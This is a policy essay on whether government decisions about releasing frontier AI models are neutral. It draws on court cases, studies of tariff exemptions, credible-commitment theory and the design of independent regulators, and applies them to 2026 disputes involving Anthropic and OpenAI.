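An official could give notice, a hearing and written reasons to a lab and still hold its models to a stricter standard than a rival's. A neutral decision rests on relevant grounds that apply equally to every company, regardless of its ownership or politics. Aristotle wrote that justice is equality, but only for equals. H. L. A. Hart added that "treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until someone specifies which similarities matter.

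When the government decides whether a lab may release a model, the relevant grounds include what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and who will be able to use it, but not the chief executive's political donations. One way to test a decision is to imagine the same evidence with another company's name on it. If the official would then have decided differently, the decision wasn't neutral.

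Neutral officials can still have values. A limit on how much help a model may give hackers reflects a judgement that security is worth some inconvenience to programmers, but an official can apply it to every lab alike. Neutral decisions can also have unequal results, since a lab with weaker safeguards should expect more restrictions. Political balance doesn't guarantee neutrality, because a commission with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats could agree to favour a company that donates to both parties. Independence doesn't guarantee it, because an official whom nobody can dismiss may still dislike a company. It isn't necessary either, since a junior employee who takes orders from a minister can apply a published test correctly.

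### Hard cases

Suppose the government requires labs to protect their models against theft by foreign spies, and only one lab currently meets the standard. The rule gives that lab a temporary monopoly, but it is still neutral if officials chose the level of protection because of the threat and other labs could reach it by doing the same work. It would be suspicious if the winning lab had proposed the standard, or if the rule specified that lab's own equipment. Officials should be willing to keep the rule if a different lab turns out to qualify instead.

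Neutrality requires officials to apply a law equally, as well as wording it the same for everyone, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco had banned laundries in wooden buildings unless the city's supervisors consented, which made some sense as a fire precaution. The supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants but let about 80 people who were not Chinese run the same business in similar conditions. The ordinance gave no criteria for consent, so the supervisors never had to explain why they treated the two groups differently. The Court held that administering a fair-looking law so unequally violated the Constitution.

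A threshold can protect established companies or burden them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, but it is a reasonable way to identify companies that can afford the paperwork. A threshold that depends on what competitors have released is harder to justify. The Center for American Progress describes frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and notes that this benchmark moves. Under this definition, a model with dangerous hacking skills might need review in June but not in December, merely because other companies had released something better. A lab slightly behind the leaders could release the same capabilities without review. A threshold based on what a model can do avoids this problem, though officials may have to raise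 it as defences improve.

An official may dislike a company and still be right about its model. American courts apply a test from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977) to mixed motives. A school board had declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about an internal memorandum and made obscene gestures at pupils. The board could win by showing that it would have let him go for the gestures alone. By the same reasoning, a restriction on a dangerous model is justified if the official would have restricted a friend's model on the same evidence. But dislike can also influence which models an official examines. A tax inspector who audits only her enemies is biased even if she finds a real error in every return.

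### Judging a model's politics

Political bias in a model is particularly difficult to judge neutrally. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI", requiring federal agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. Its example of a dogma to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion, which Democrats tend to support.

A tester can check some kinds of even-handedness by asking a model to write essays for and against a tax cut, or jokes about politicians from each party, and comparing the quality of the answers and the number of refusals. This doesn't help with factual questions on which the parties disagree. Many Republicans believe that Trump won the 2020 election, and a model that gave their view equal weight would mislead people.

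American regulators have tried to enforce political balance before. Until 1987, the Federal Communications Commission's fairness doctrine required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Bill Ruder, who worked in the Commerce Department under President Kennedy, later said that Democrats had used the doctrine to "challenge and harass" right-wing stations.

A safety review could drift in the same direction. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how China first required internet platforms to register their algorithms, then in 2023 added security assessments for public chatbots. Regulators then withheld approval until satisfied that a model reflected "core socialist values". Loesel, an analyst at the free-market James Madison Institute, fears that American officials might start by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and eventually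 question why a model disagrees with federal policy. The progressive Center for American Progress can also imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release.

Neither offers evidence that American officials have made such a demand. The First Amendment would also give a lab a defence that Chinese companies lack, but only if the lab were willing to sue. A company waiting for permission to launch has good reason to give in quietly, so it would be safer to keep political content out of release decisions altogether.

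### Retaliation, favours and secret rules

Officials can delay a company's AI model to punish the company for criticism or to help a competitor they favor. Either way, other companies learn what to avoid saying and whom to please.

Officials may also have money or careers at stake. During Trump's first term, R Street Institute's *Trump pledged to drain the swamp* criticized the officials in charge of steel tariffs. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had owned a company that benefited from protection, and Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer had represented the domestic steel industry as a lawyer and lobbyist. In AI, the Center for American Progress raises the possibility that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in.

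Unpublished rules can favour some companies even if every official is honest, because only some companies know them. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House showed its testing framework to selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs.

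If the officials consulted the companies whose models were most likely to need review, that may explain who saw the framework in August, but it doesn't justify withholding the finished text from everyone else. Open-source developers especially need advance notice because they can't withdraw a model after people have downloaded it.

### The Medici vicious circle

Favours to a large company can also lead to more favours. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. A company uses its money to gain political influence, then uses that influence to make more money. Zingales argues that market power increases both the need for influence and the ability to get it. A company with large profits has more to lose if the government turns against it. Its promises of future jobs are also more believable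 to officials, who expect the company to survive.

One of his examples is Citigroup, which merged with an insurer in 1998 although the law did not allow the combination. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin worked to persuade fellow Democrats to change the law. He left office in July 1999, the day after the House passed its version, and Citigroup hired him that October at $15 million a year. Citigroup might have wanted Rubin anyway, so the timing doesn't prove a bargain, but outsiders can't easily rule one out.

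Zingales doesn't think the circle is inevitable, because it depends on conditions such as free media, independent prosecutors and judges, and campaign finance rules. He wants a "goldilocks" balance in which the state is strong enough to enforce rules but not strong enough to seize what companies earn. He also warns that a state that is too strong can take most of the return on an investment without taking the property. AIER, a free-market research institute, objected that he had missed the possibility of governments controlling companies in practice without owning them, which is a little unfair given that warning. But the objection is a useful reminder that the circle can start with the government, where most of the pressure came from in 2026.

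Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) applies the idea to frontier labs in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, an article about a Supreme Court ruling on independent agencies. He thinks a few "national champion" companies may come to dominate the industry. A lab that gets its models approved sooner would then earn more, become more important to the government and be harder to refuse next time. He notes that the executive has been harder on Anthropic so far but could later do unusual favours for Anthropic or one of its competitors.

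### Evidence from tariff exemptions

The best evidence that officials have used this kind of discretion politically comes from trade. In 2018 Trump began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and importers could ask the US Trade Representative's office to exempt particular products. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, of which the office approved 14.6 per cent. They compared the decisions with donations by the companies' political action committees, which pass money from employees and shareholders to candidates. The donations dated from the 2016 election cycle, so companies probably did not make them with the tariffs in mind.

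The researchers used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans, relative to the company's size, raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. That is about the same as the 3.3-point drop for companies that failed one of the official criteria because they could buy a substitute from outside China.

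The results held when Fotak and colleagues controlled for state, industry and number of employees. But companies don't donate at random, and those that give to Republicans may differ in ways the data don't capture. Most donors gave to both parties, which makes the two effects harder to separate. An exemption covered every importer of the same product, so a reward to a friend could help the friend's competitors too. The study covers only one administration, and later ones may have behaved differently.

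Fotak and colleagues found no such pattern in a parallel programme for steel and aluminium. The Commerce Department approved about 89 per cent of the 14,671 requests they examined, and neither donations nor lobbying affected the outcome. They attribute this to better oversight, because the department posted applications for public comment and an inspector general monitored the process. That is plausible, but the procedure was still not a model one. The inspector general warned in 2019 that decisions did not appear to rest on evidence in the record, according to *Who obtains political exemptions?* (Born, Brown and Hasija, 2024).

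Born and colleagues studied 163,522 steel requests and found that companies that spent more on lobbying were less likely to succeed, perhaps because officials did not want to appear to be doing favours. An objection from an American steel producer cut the odds of approval by about 95 per cent. Officials were supposed to ask whether American producers could supply the steel, so an objection was relevant evidence and not necessarily a sign of the industry influence that R Street complained of. The requests went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also issued the Fable directive in 2026.

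An earlier study, *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney* (Fisman, Fisman and colleagues, 2012), found no benefit from political ties. It measured how investors valued companies' board links to Dick Cheney when events changed his political fortunes or his power to help. The value was "precisely estimated as zero", which Fisman and colleagues took as a sign that American institutions were keeping favouritism under control. Their study measured what investors expected, whereas Fotak and colleagues examined the decisions themselves. Together, the studies suggest that officials sometimes favour political friends when they decide cases one by one, and that procedure may make this less likely.

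### Why a few outcomes prove little

Researchers could look for favouritism in the tariff programmes because officials had made thousands of decisions. Frontier labs release too few models for a similar analysis. Suppose labs A and B each have three models under review, and officials restrict three of the six. Even if officials chose at random, all three restrictions would fall on A 1 time in 20, because only one of the 20 possible combinations consists of A's three models. They would all fall on one lab or the other 1 time in 10.

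Even these figures overstate the evidence of bias. Company A might have built the most capable models, in which case a neutral official would restrict it more often. One safety problem might have led to all three restrictions, which would then amount to a single decision. An even split wouldn't prove neutrality either, because a biased official can restrict one of B's models to appear fair.

People who start with different suspicions would also reach different conclusions. Suppose a biased official would certainly restrict all three of A's models, while a neutral one would do so 1 time in 20. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees all three restricted should raise their estimate of the chance of bias from 5 per cent to about 51 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent, depending on where they started.

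Published grounds make it possible to check whether officials treated two companies alike, which a count of outcomes can't establish. Suppose officials had announced in advance that they would restrict any model scoring above 50 on a hacking test. If company A's models scored 70, 75 and 80 and company B's all scored below 40, a neutral official would restrict all of A's and none of B's. If one of B's models had also scored 70 and officials had let it through, they would need to explain that decision. Officials have to announce the threshold before they know the scores, because otherwise they could choose one that falls between the two companies. If the scores are secret, a judge or inspector with a security clearance could compare them.

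### Two readings of the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI

Because officials published no grounds for their decisions, the events of 2026 can be read as the government singling out a company it disliked. Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Commerce then forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on sale, whereas officials only asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Wilf-Townsend points out that Anthropic had spent two months on a limited release and in talks with the government before launching those models, and that its direct competitors may have been in a similar position. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that outsiders could hardly tell whether officials were worried about safety or trying to crush the company.

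On the other reading, officials treated the companies differently because their circumstances differed. Anthropic had refused a contract clause that the Pentagon wanted from all its AI suppliers, while OpenAI had reached an agreement. The appeals court majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Fable 5 was already on sale when officials heard of the loophole, so they could no longer ask for a delay. OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6, and it agreed to the request, so Commerce did not need to issue an order. The government also restricted both companies, which is hard to explain as simple favouritism towards OpenAI.

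Some selection is unavoidable too. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court gave the example of a traffic officer who tickets one of many speeding drivers. The driver can't complain merely because the others weren't ticketed. Commerce had a report about Fable 5 and perhaps none about its rivals.

In the Pentagon dispute, the evidence of bias is weaker for the loss of the contract than for the wider ban. Any customer may drop a supplier that refuses its terms, and the clause was the same for everyone. But refusing a military clause has little to do with whether the State Department should use Claude, and the president's announcement attacked the company's politics. Judge Henderson feared in her dissent that the Pentagon would have put the same label on any supplier that refused. If so, its policy was neutral, and the objection is instead that it was very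 harsh.

The export control decision is harder to judge. Anthropic's comparison with less capable models can't settle it, since the company chose those models and ran the tests itself. The public doesn't know whether Commerce tried the technique on OpenAI's or Google's models, or whether it asked Anthropic for a voluntary limit before issuing the order. If officials did both, the difference in treatment was probably neutral. If they did neither, it is reasonable to suspect bias even if Fable 5 was dangerous.

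## Executive discretion: the case for and against

Executive discretion is the freedom of a president, minister or official to decide a case that no rule settles. When the Commerce Department heard about the loophole in Fable 5, for example, it could order Anthropic to withdraw the model, ask for a voluntary limit or wait for more evidence, and no rule determined which. Every government needs some discretion, so the dispute about AI models is over how much officials should have and who should check how they use it.

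### Degrees of discretion

The classic study of discretion is *Discretionary Justice* (1969), by the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis. By his definition, officials have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them a choice, including the choice to do nothing. An official who ignores a rule that nobody enforces therefore has discretion too. According to Remington's 1969 review of the book, Davis imagined a scale from fixed rules to total discretion and thought that each kind of decision had a best point on it.

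For the release of an AI model, the scale might look like this:

- Fixed rule: the law bars any model that scores above 50 on a particular hacking test, and the official only has to read the score.
- Standard: the law bars models that pose an unreasonable risk and lists what to consider, but the official has to judge how much risk is unreasonable.
- Reviewable choice: the official may restrict any model for the sake of national security, but must give reasons, and a judge can overturn the decision.
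- Unreviewable choice: the official may restrict any model for any reason, and nobody can overturn the decision.

The Fable directive was close to the last of these, because Commerce published no standard and Anthropic had only narrow grounds for going to court.

Davis wanted governments to confine discretion by setting its outer limits, structure it through open policies and stated reasons, and check it by having someone else review the decisions. Remington applied this advice to a riot in Madison, Wisconsin, in May 1969. The police had allowed a dance on one street, then tried to prevent another a few blocks away because a city ordinance prohibited it. Three days of disorder followed. The police said they had allowed the first dance only because they were short of officers, but students knew that the city closed streets in richer areas for soap box derbies and block parties. Remington thought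 much of the students' frustration might have come from how the police made the decision. He wanted the police to adopt a public policy on such events, explain it and let the city council review it.

Davis was less clear about what should happen if officials didn't follow his advice. Havighurst (1972) wrote in the *Foreword* to a collection of articles on the book that Davis often seemed merely to appeal to "administrators' better instincts". He added that bureaucrats are probably as likely as anyone else to pursue their own interests.

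### The case for leaving decisions to the executive

An executive can act quickly. Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument in *The Federalist 70* (1788), writing that one person will generally act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than a group. He thought disagreement was useful in a legislature, where haste does more harm than delay, but that in an executive it only obstructs a decision somebody has to carry out. If a new model were helping criminals break into hospital computers, the commerce secretary could sign an order that afternoon, while a commission would have to meet, hear the evidence and vote.

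Expert agencies can also be too slow to admit a danger. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft while the Federal Aviation Administration was still saying it had no basis to do so. President Trump announced the American grounding a day later. The agency said it had changed its mind because of new satellite data, so it isn't clear how much the president contributed. But a politician who fears a disaster during his term has a strong reason to act.

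The executive also has intelligence. A lab can learn that its model finds a certain kind of software flaw, but the National Security Agency may know that a foreign government is already exploiting that flaw, or that American spies are. Officials can't share all of this with a company or a panel of outside experts, and they may need to act before an adversary realises what they know.

Hamilton also argued that voters can hold one person responsible, while several people who share a decision can blame each other. His example was New York, where the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public could not tell who was at fault.

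*Presidential Administration* (Kagan 2001) updated this argument. Elena Kagan, who had worked in President Clinton's White House and now sits on the Supreme Court, argued that presidents make the bureaucracy easier to understand, because the public and the press watch them closely, and more responsive, because they need support from the whole country. She accepted that presidents also serve narrower interests, but argued that when they have less control, others such as career staff, interest groups and congressional committees have more, and all of these have weaker ties to the national public.

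Finally, rules may lag behind the technology, whereas an official with discretion can judge each model as it arrives. In 2023 President Biden required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, points out in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that a capability that needs huge computing resources today will need far less in six, 12 or 18 months. He wrote on June 26 that a safety standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September.

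### How much discretion these arguments justify

All four arguments are good reasons to give the executive some power, but they don't justify as much freedom as officials had in 2026. An emergency may require an order that takes effect at once, but the order could lapse after two weeks unless officials justify it to someone else. Officials with access to intelligence can apply published criteria to secret facts. A president who is personally responsible for a decision can still have to follow a rule about how to make it. Hamilton argued for one executive instead of several, which is a separate question from how much freedom the law should leave that executive.

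The problem of outdated rules is harder, but rules don't have to prescribe the same action in every case. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, written about economic policy, explains that a rule can set out in advance how officials will respond to different circumstances. A rule for AI could require more safeguards as a model's test scores rise, and the agency could revise the tests every few months, as long as it published the changes before applying them. Even so, some dangers will turn up that nobody thought to test for. This is the best reason to leave officials some discretion, but it doesn't extend to routine releases.

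Kagan also limited her own argument. She thought presidents should not override purely scientific findings, direct prosecutions or interfere in agency proceedings about particular people or companies. She was especially worried about prosecutions, where "personal favors and vendettas" could replace professional judgement. She also wanted presidents to act openly, as Clinton usually did when he announced orders to his departments. If presidents influence agencies in secret, she wrote, they have more freedom to serve narrow interests.

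The Fable directive concerned one company, depended on a technical judgement and came with little public explanation. A defender could reply that national security is the president's own responsibility and that an export control isn't a prosecution. That is a fair reply to the claim that the president should not have been involved, but Kagan's worry still applies, because officials can also pursue favours and vendettas while citing national security. Pierce (2026), in *Justice Kagan's Presidential Administration Article Twenty-Five Years Later*, concludes that Kagan, now a Justice, almost certainly disagrees with nearly everything she wrote as a professor in favour of Clinton's approach.

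The case against broad executive discretion has five premises. Each is open to a serious objection.

### Premise 1: the stakes are large for rivals and for political power

Ball writes that a frontier lab recovers a significant part of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Suppose a lab expects to earn $3 billion during a three-month lead. If its rivals keep to their schedules, a one-month delay will cost it about $1 billion, and some of its customers will go to those rivals. An official can therefore do a company great harm by delaying permission, even without refusing it.

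Ball also worries about political power. If only a few organisations may use the best models, they will probably be ones that are already powerful, including the federal government. He considers this incompatible with a democratic republic. He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, and OpenAI benefits from wide releases, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives.

Governments already make decisions with comparable stakes. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can wipe out most of a small company's value by rejecting its only drug. High stakes are therefore no reason to keep the government out, but they are a reason for the legal safeguards that apply to drug approvals, and we would expect similar limits on government decisions about AI models.

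### Premise 2: officials have motives unrelated to safety

Officials may want to reward donors, punish critics or avoid embarrassment, and evidence from tariff exemptions suggests these motives sometimes affect their decisions.

But other decision-makers have motives too. A commissioner may hope for a job in the industry, and an auditor may want to keep a client. Kagan's comparison is useful because critics of executive discretion have to show that somebody else would be better, or that limits would improve the president's decisions, not just that presidents are imperfect.

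A president who dislikes an AI lab can try to delay its models, cancel its military contracts, restrict its exports and direct prosecutors to investigate it, all at once. A specialised regulator can delay the models but can't do the other three. The Cato Institute also thinks AI companies are particularly exposed to retaliation because people can use their products to create political speech. Officials who object to what a model writes can cite its hacking capabilities as a reason to restrict it.

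### Premise 3: outsiders can't check secret technical claims

If officials say that a model is too dangerous and that the evidence is classified, the public has little basis for judging the claim. Wilf-Townsend calls such a claim "essentially unreviewable". Within days of the Fable directive, a large group of cybersecurity experts argued that it had harmed security without a compelling justification. Even they could not examine the government's evidence, and the rest of the public had to decide whether to trust that undisclosed evidence or the account of a company with a lot of money at stake.

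Secrecy doesn't prevent all checking, however, because inspectors general, members of the congressional intelligence committees and judges can see classified material. But they may not be able to tell whether a hacking test was a good one, and a congressional inquiry can easily take longer than the restriction lasts. The premise is therefore too strong if it means that nobody outside the executive could ever check a secret claim, but in 2026 nobody with the clearance, skill and independence to check one had the job of doing so quickly.

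Wilf-Townsend thinks it would be unwise to take security reviews away from the executive, but he suggests that independent experts do the routine testing, so that officials have fewer opportunities to disguise a political decision as a technical one and the public has test results to compare with the government's claims.

### Premise 4: elections are too blunt to correct single decisions

A voter has one vote for president every four years to express a view on taxes, wars, abortion and everything else. Few people would change their vote because of a twelve-day delay to GPT-5.6. Kagan admitted that a single regulatory decision probably plays only a small role in how the public judges a president. A president in a second term can't run again.

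She replied that presidents also need public support between elections, to get things done and to help their successors. When President George W. Bush withdrew some of Clinton's regulations in 2001, the public outcry led him to quickly show support for other popular regulations. So public opinion can sometimes correct a particular decision without an election.

Public accountability works best when many people feel the effects of a decision and can tell whether it was wrong. Withdrawing a model affects millions of users, so an outcry is possible, but without the evidence they can't judge whether the model was dangerous. A quiet favour to one lab may attract no attention. Kagan's example of a president ignoring the public is the pardons Clinton granted on his last day in office. These were decisions about named individuals, made when voters could no longer do anything about them.

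### Premise 5: a promise is not credible if officials can freely break it

If officials respond to these concerns by promising to treat every lab fairly, labs need to know whether they will keep that promise when it becomes inconvenient. A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because whoever made it either cannot break it or would be worse off for doing so.

Even a well-meaning government can do worse with discretion than with a fixed rule. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a flood plain where the government doesn't want anyone to live. The government announces that it won't build dams or levees, but people build houses there anyway because they expect it to protect them once there are enough houses. The government then pays for levees, because protecting the houses is the best choice once they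 are there. It would have done better with a law against building on the flood plain.

Patents have a similar problem in reverse. Once a drug exists, the public is best off if every company can copy it. But if inventors expect this, fewer will do the research. The government therefore promises a patent for a fixed number of years and accepts higher prices until it expires.

The mathematics is fairly simple. Let x be what people do first, π the policy that the government adopts afterwards, and S the welfare of society. A government that decides case by case waits until x has happened and then chooses the π that makes S as large as possible. It ignores the fact that people chose x because of the π they expected. The best rule takes account of an additional effect:

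(change in x from expecting a different π) × (change in S from the change in x)

Deciding case by case does no harm if people's expectations of future policy don't affect their decisions now, or if those decisions have no effect on society's objectives. Otherwise a government can usually do better by following a rule. Kydland and Prescott assumed that officials knew the effects of their policies and wanted what society wanted, so their argument applies to an ideal president as well as a vindictive one.

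Suppose a telephone network costs $100 million to build and $5 million a year to run, and the company needs to earn $15 million a year to justify the investment. Once the network is built, the government can cut prices until the company earns only $6 million a year. The company will keep operating because that still covers its running costs, but it would not have built the network if it had expected the cut.

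Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many different regulatory procedures produced satisfactory results, as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, companies did not make long-term investments. Some countries needed inflexible rules to restrain officials, and in some cases public ownership was the only workable option.

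*Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) argues that in Britain the commitment depended on the courts' tradition of upholding contracts. It could survive changes of regulators and ministers. Jamaica left officials very little discretion, and Spiller and Sampson found that its telephone sector performed reasonably well. But the same rules that limited officials also gave one company a monopoly and kept adjusting charges to provide a return that many considered too high, and the public objected to the price.

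This evidence comes from telephone companies in only five countries, and frontier labs are a different kind of business. But like a telephone company, a lab has already spent most of the money on a model by the time it asks to release it. The lab then has only a few months to earn that money back, so officials have the most power over it at that point.

Officials have a reason to keep their word to AI labs, because if they treat one lab unfairly, others will cooperate less. This concern for reputation might be enough to keep officials fair when the same people expect to deal with each other for many years. But officials often leave after a year or two, and a president can serve only two terms, so someone else may face the consequences of a broken promise. One president's personal assurance also doesn't bind the next.

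### Why a lab might hide a danger

Credible promises also matter for safety, because officials depend on labs to tell them about problems. Suppose a lab discovers that its unreleased model can help someone break into power stations. To use invented numbers, the lab gains 10 if it reports this early, perhaps because government experts help fix the problem. But it loses 200 if officials misuse the report, such as by leaking it to a competitor or using it as an excuse to punish the lab.

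If p is the chance of misuse, the lab's expected gain from reporting is 10 − 200p, which is positive only if p is below 5 per cent. At 8 per cent, the lab expects to lose 6, so it keeps quiet. If the early warning would have been worth 1,000 to everyone else, they lose that benefit because the lab avoided an expected loss of 6.

Suppose Congress now forbids officials to use such reports for anything except safety, and the chance of misuse falls to 3 per cent. The lab expects to gain 4, so it reports. Political insulation, meaning rules that keep politicians from using a regulator's decisions to reward or punish companies, can therefore help safety as well as the companies. It is particularly useful for labs on bad terms with the government. Without insulation, a lab that the president likes might put the chance of misuse at 1 per cent and report anyway, while one that he has attacked might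 put it at 20 per cent and not report, so officials would learn least from the labs they distrust.

The government could instead make reporting compulsory and punish labs that hide dangers. Suppose a silent lab has a one-in-five chance of being caught and paying a penalty of 100. Silence now costs it 20 on average, so it will report as long as the chance of misuse is below 15 per cent. Penalties help, but they work less well for dangers that nobody has found yet, because a lab that fears the consequences can choose not to test for them. Employees can also write vague reports that technically comply.

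American pilots were likewise reluctant to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about their own mistakes, so NASA, which can't punish them, has collected the reports since 1976 and removed the names. The FAA generally doesn't use those reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

AI would need an exception of this kind. If a lab reports that a model already on sale is helping people attack hospitals, officials must be able to stop it, even though this makes labs less willing to report. The law could settle the compromise in advance, as patent law does, perhaps by giving a lab that reports a flaw a fixed time to fix it unless people are in immediate danger.

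The events of 2026 may have made labs more cautious about cooperating. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic says officials helped test Fable 5 and assured the company it was safe before the government restricted it. Cato also thinks companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. If both are right, labs have good reason to take part in the tests but little reason to volunteer anything the tests miss. There is no public evidence yet that a lab has hidden a danger for this reason.

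### Any president, or this one?

Four of the premises would hold under any president. A delay would be just as expensive for a lab, classified evidence would be just as hard to verify, and an election would be just as blunt a check on the president. A more trustworthy president could make more believable promises, but only until the next one took office. Labs plan several years ahead, so they have to consider who the next president might be.

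Improper motives are the exception, since they vary from one president to another. Trump's public attacks on Anthropic's politics make it easier to suspect him of retaliation than to suspect a president who had said nothing. Critics who object only to his hostility would have little reason to want limits under a successor they trusted. But the problem isn't confined to one party. Ball compares AI companies' position to the cryptocurrency industry's under Biden. After what he calls the "raw exercise of state power" against that industry, even most of its libertarians came to prefer clear regulation.

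An administration can also change its mind under the same president. Ball recalls that a draft executive order, leaked about seven months before he wrote, dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". By June the same administration was holding back models because of their risks. It may well have been right to change its view, but its earlier view would have been little help to a lab trying to predict its decisions.

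### What commentators concluded from 2026

Ball comes closer to defending the June intervention than most of its critics do. He considers the security concerns legitimate and says the administration was "not at all directionally wrong" to think that something had to be done. He blames some officials and outside allies for playing down the risks until it was too late to prepare. But he argues that nobody, including the officials themselves, knew what a lab had to do to get a model approved. The head of CAISI, the government's AI testing unit, had lost his job within days of being hired, and the rest of its staff had reportedly been told to stop work for much of the crisis.

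Ball was too pessimistic in predicting that officials would keep refusing general releases until they had a safety standard. Fable 5 returned five days after his essay and GPT-5.6 received approval a week later, though the testing framework was not ready until August. Officials without a standard can approve releases as well as refuse them, which is better for the companies but doesn't make the decisions easier to predict.

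The Cato Institute is much more suspicious of regulation but reaches a similar conclusion. It considers the informal system worse in some ways than formal licensing, because a company can't find out who made a decision or challenge it. That argument is convincing on fairness, but the informal system was faster. For comparison, the Food and Drug Administration normally aims to review a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. Cato wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do.

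The left-leaning Center for American Progress objected to the same secrecy and lack of standards. Wilf-Townsend adds that political insulation should also appeal to people who want stricter regulation, because a president could protect a favoured lab from rules that everyone else must follow. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute backed the government in the Pentagon dispute but accepted that courts should keep reviewing national security claims.

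These writers agree more about the problem than about the solution. Their agreement doesn't prove the objections right, but it makes them harder to dismiss as hostility to Trump or to regulation.

Together, the arguments justify limits on what officials may do to a particular lab. A law should specify which dangers justify holding back a model, let officials act at once in an emergency, and require them to defend the decision soon afterwards to someone they don't control. These limits don't determine which institution should make the decision, since Congress could impose them all on the commerce secretary and leave the power where it is. Anyone proposing to move that power to another body would have to show that the body would have better motives, could see the classified evidence, and could keep its promises under pressure from a lab or a president.

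## Independence: what it consists of and how existing regulators keep it

Many proposals would move decisions about AI models to an independent regulator. This is a public body with legal powers over an industry, and elected politicians can't direct or dismiss its leaders at will. Independence is a matter of degree, and an agency can have some parts of it without others. For example, a president who can't dismiss a commissioner may still be able to cut the agency's budget until it has no staff left to test models.

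### The parts of independence

A regulator's independence depends heavily on how its members are appointed, since a president who has chosen every commissioner may never need to threaten one. A law can require the legislature to approve appointees, set professional qualifications or limit how many members belong to one party. In a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the executive appointed the heads of most regulators and parliament appointed 15 per cent. Only eight regulators used a search committee to find a new chair.

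A long fixed term lets an official outlast the politician who appointed her. It works best if it is not renewable, because an official who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. The typical regulator in the *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009* (2009) had leaders with renewable five-year terms.

Removal protection stops politicians from ending a regulator's term early because they dislike a decision. The law typically allows dismissal only for a cause such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended this protection at most federal agencies but not at the Federal Reserve, according to *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026).

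Politicians can pressure a regulator less openly through its budget. The OECD found that 88 per cent of regulators get their budgets one year at a time, so a regulator that offends the government may have its funding cut in the next budget. Staffing also affects independence. A regulator that hires its own experts can check a lab's claims itself, but one that borrows experts from a ministry or from the labs depends on the organisation that supplies them.

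Prior review means that someone else has to approve a regulator's decision before it takes effect. Courts review decisions afterwards, in public, and give reasons, whereas a White House official who asks for changes to a draft may leave no record. Requiring the regulator to publish its votes, evidence and reasons can't prevent this interference, but it makes a sudden change of position easier to notice.

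In February 2025, Trump weakened several of these protections with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). The order requires independent agencies to send significant regulations to the White House for review before publishing them. It lets the president's budget office stop them from spending money on particular activities, as far as the law allows. Employees may not take a legal position that contradicts the president or the attorney general unless they have permission. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates but not its supervision of banks.

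The White House review covers general rules, so it wouldn't apply to a decision to license one company's model, but the clause on legal positions would. If a statute barred models that pose an "unreasonable risk", the attorney general could decide what those words mean, and the regulator's staff would have to apply that meaning to every lab.

### The arithmetic of terms

Staggered terms limit how many members one president can choose. Suppose a board has n seats, each term lasts T years, and the terms start at even intervals. A seat then opens every T/n years, and a president who serves for y years makes yn/T scheduled appointments.

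The Federal Reserve's board has seven seats with staggered 14-year terms, so one seat comes open on January 31 of each even-numbered year. A president who took office in January 2029 would fill seats in 2030 and 2032. Appointing a majority would take a second term, with the fourth seat coming open in January 2036, a year before the president left office.

Several American commissions have five members who serve five-year terms. One seat opens each year, so a new president has appointed three of the five by the third year. If he can also choose the chair from among the members, he may control the agenda well before then.

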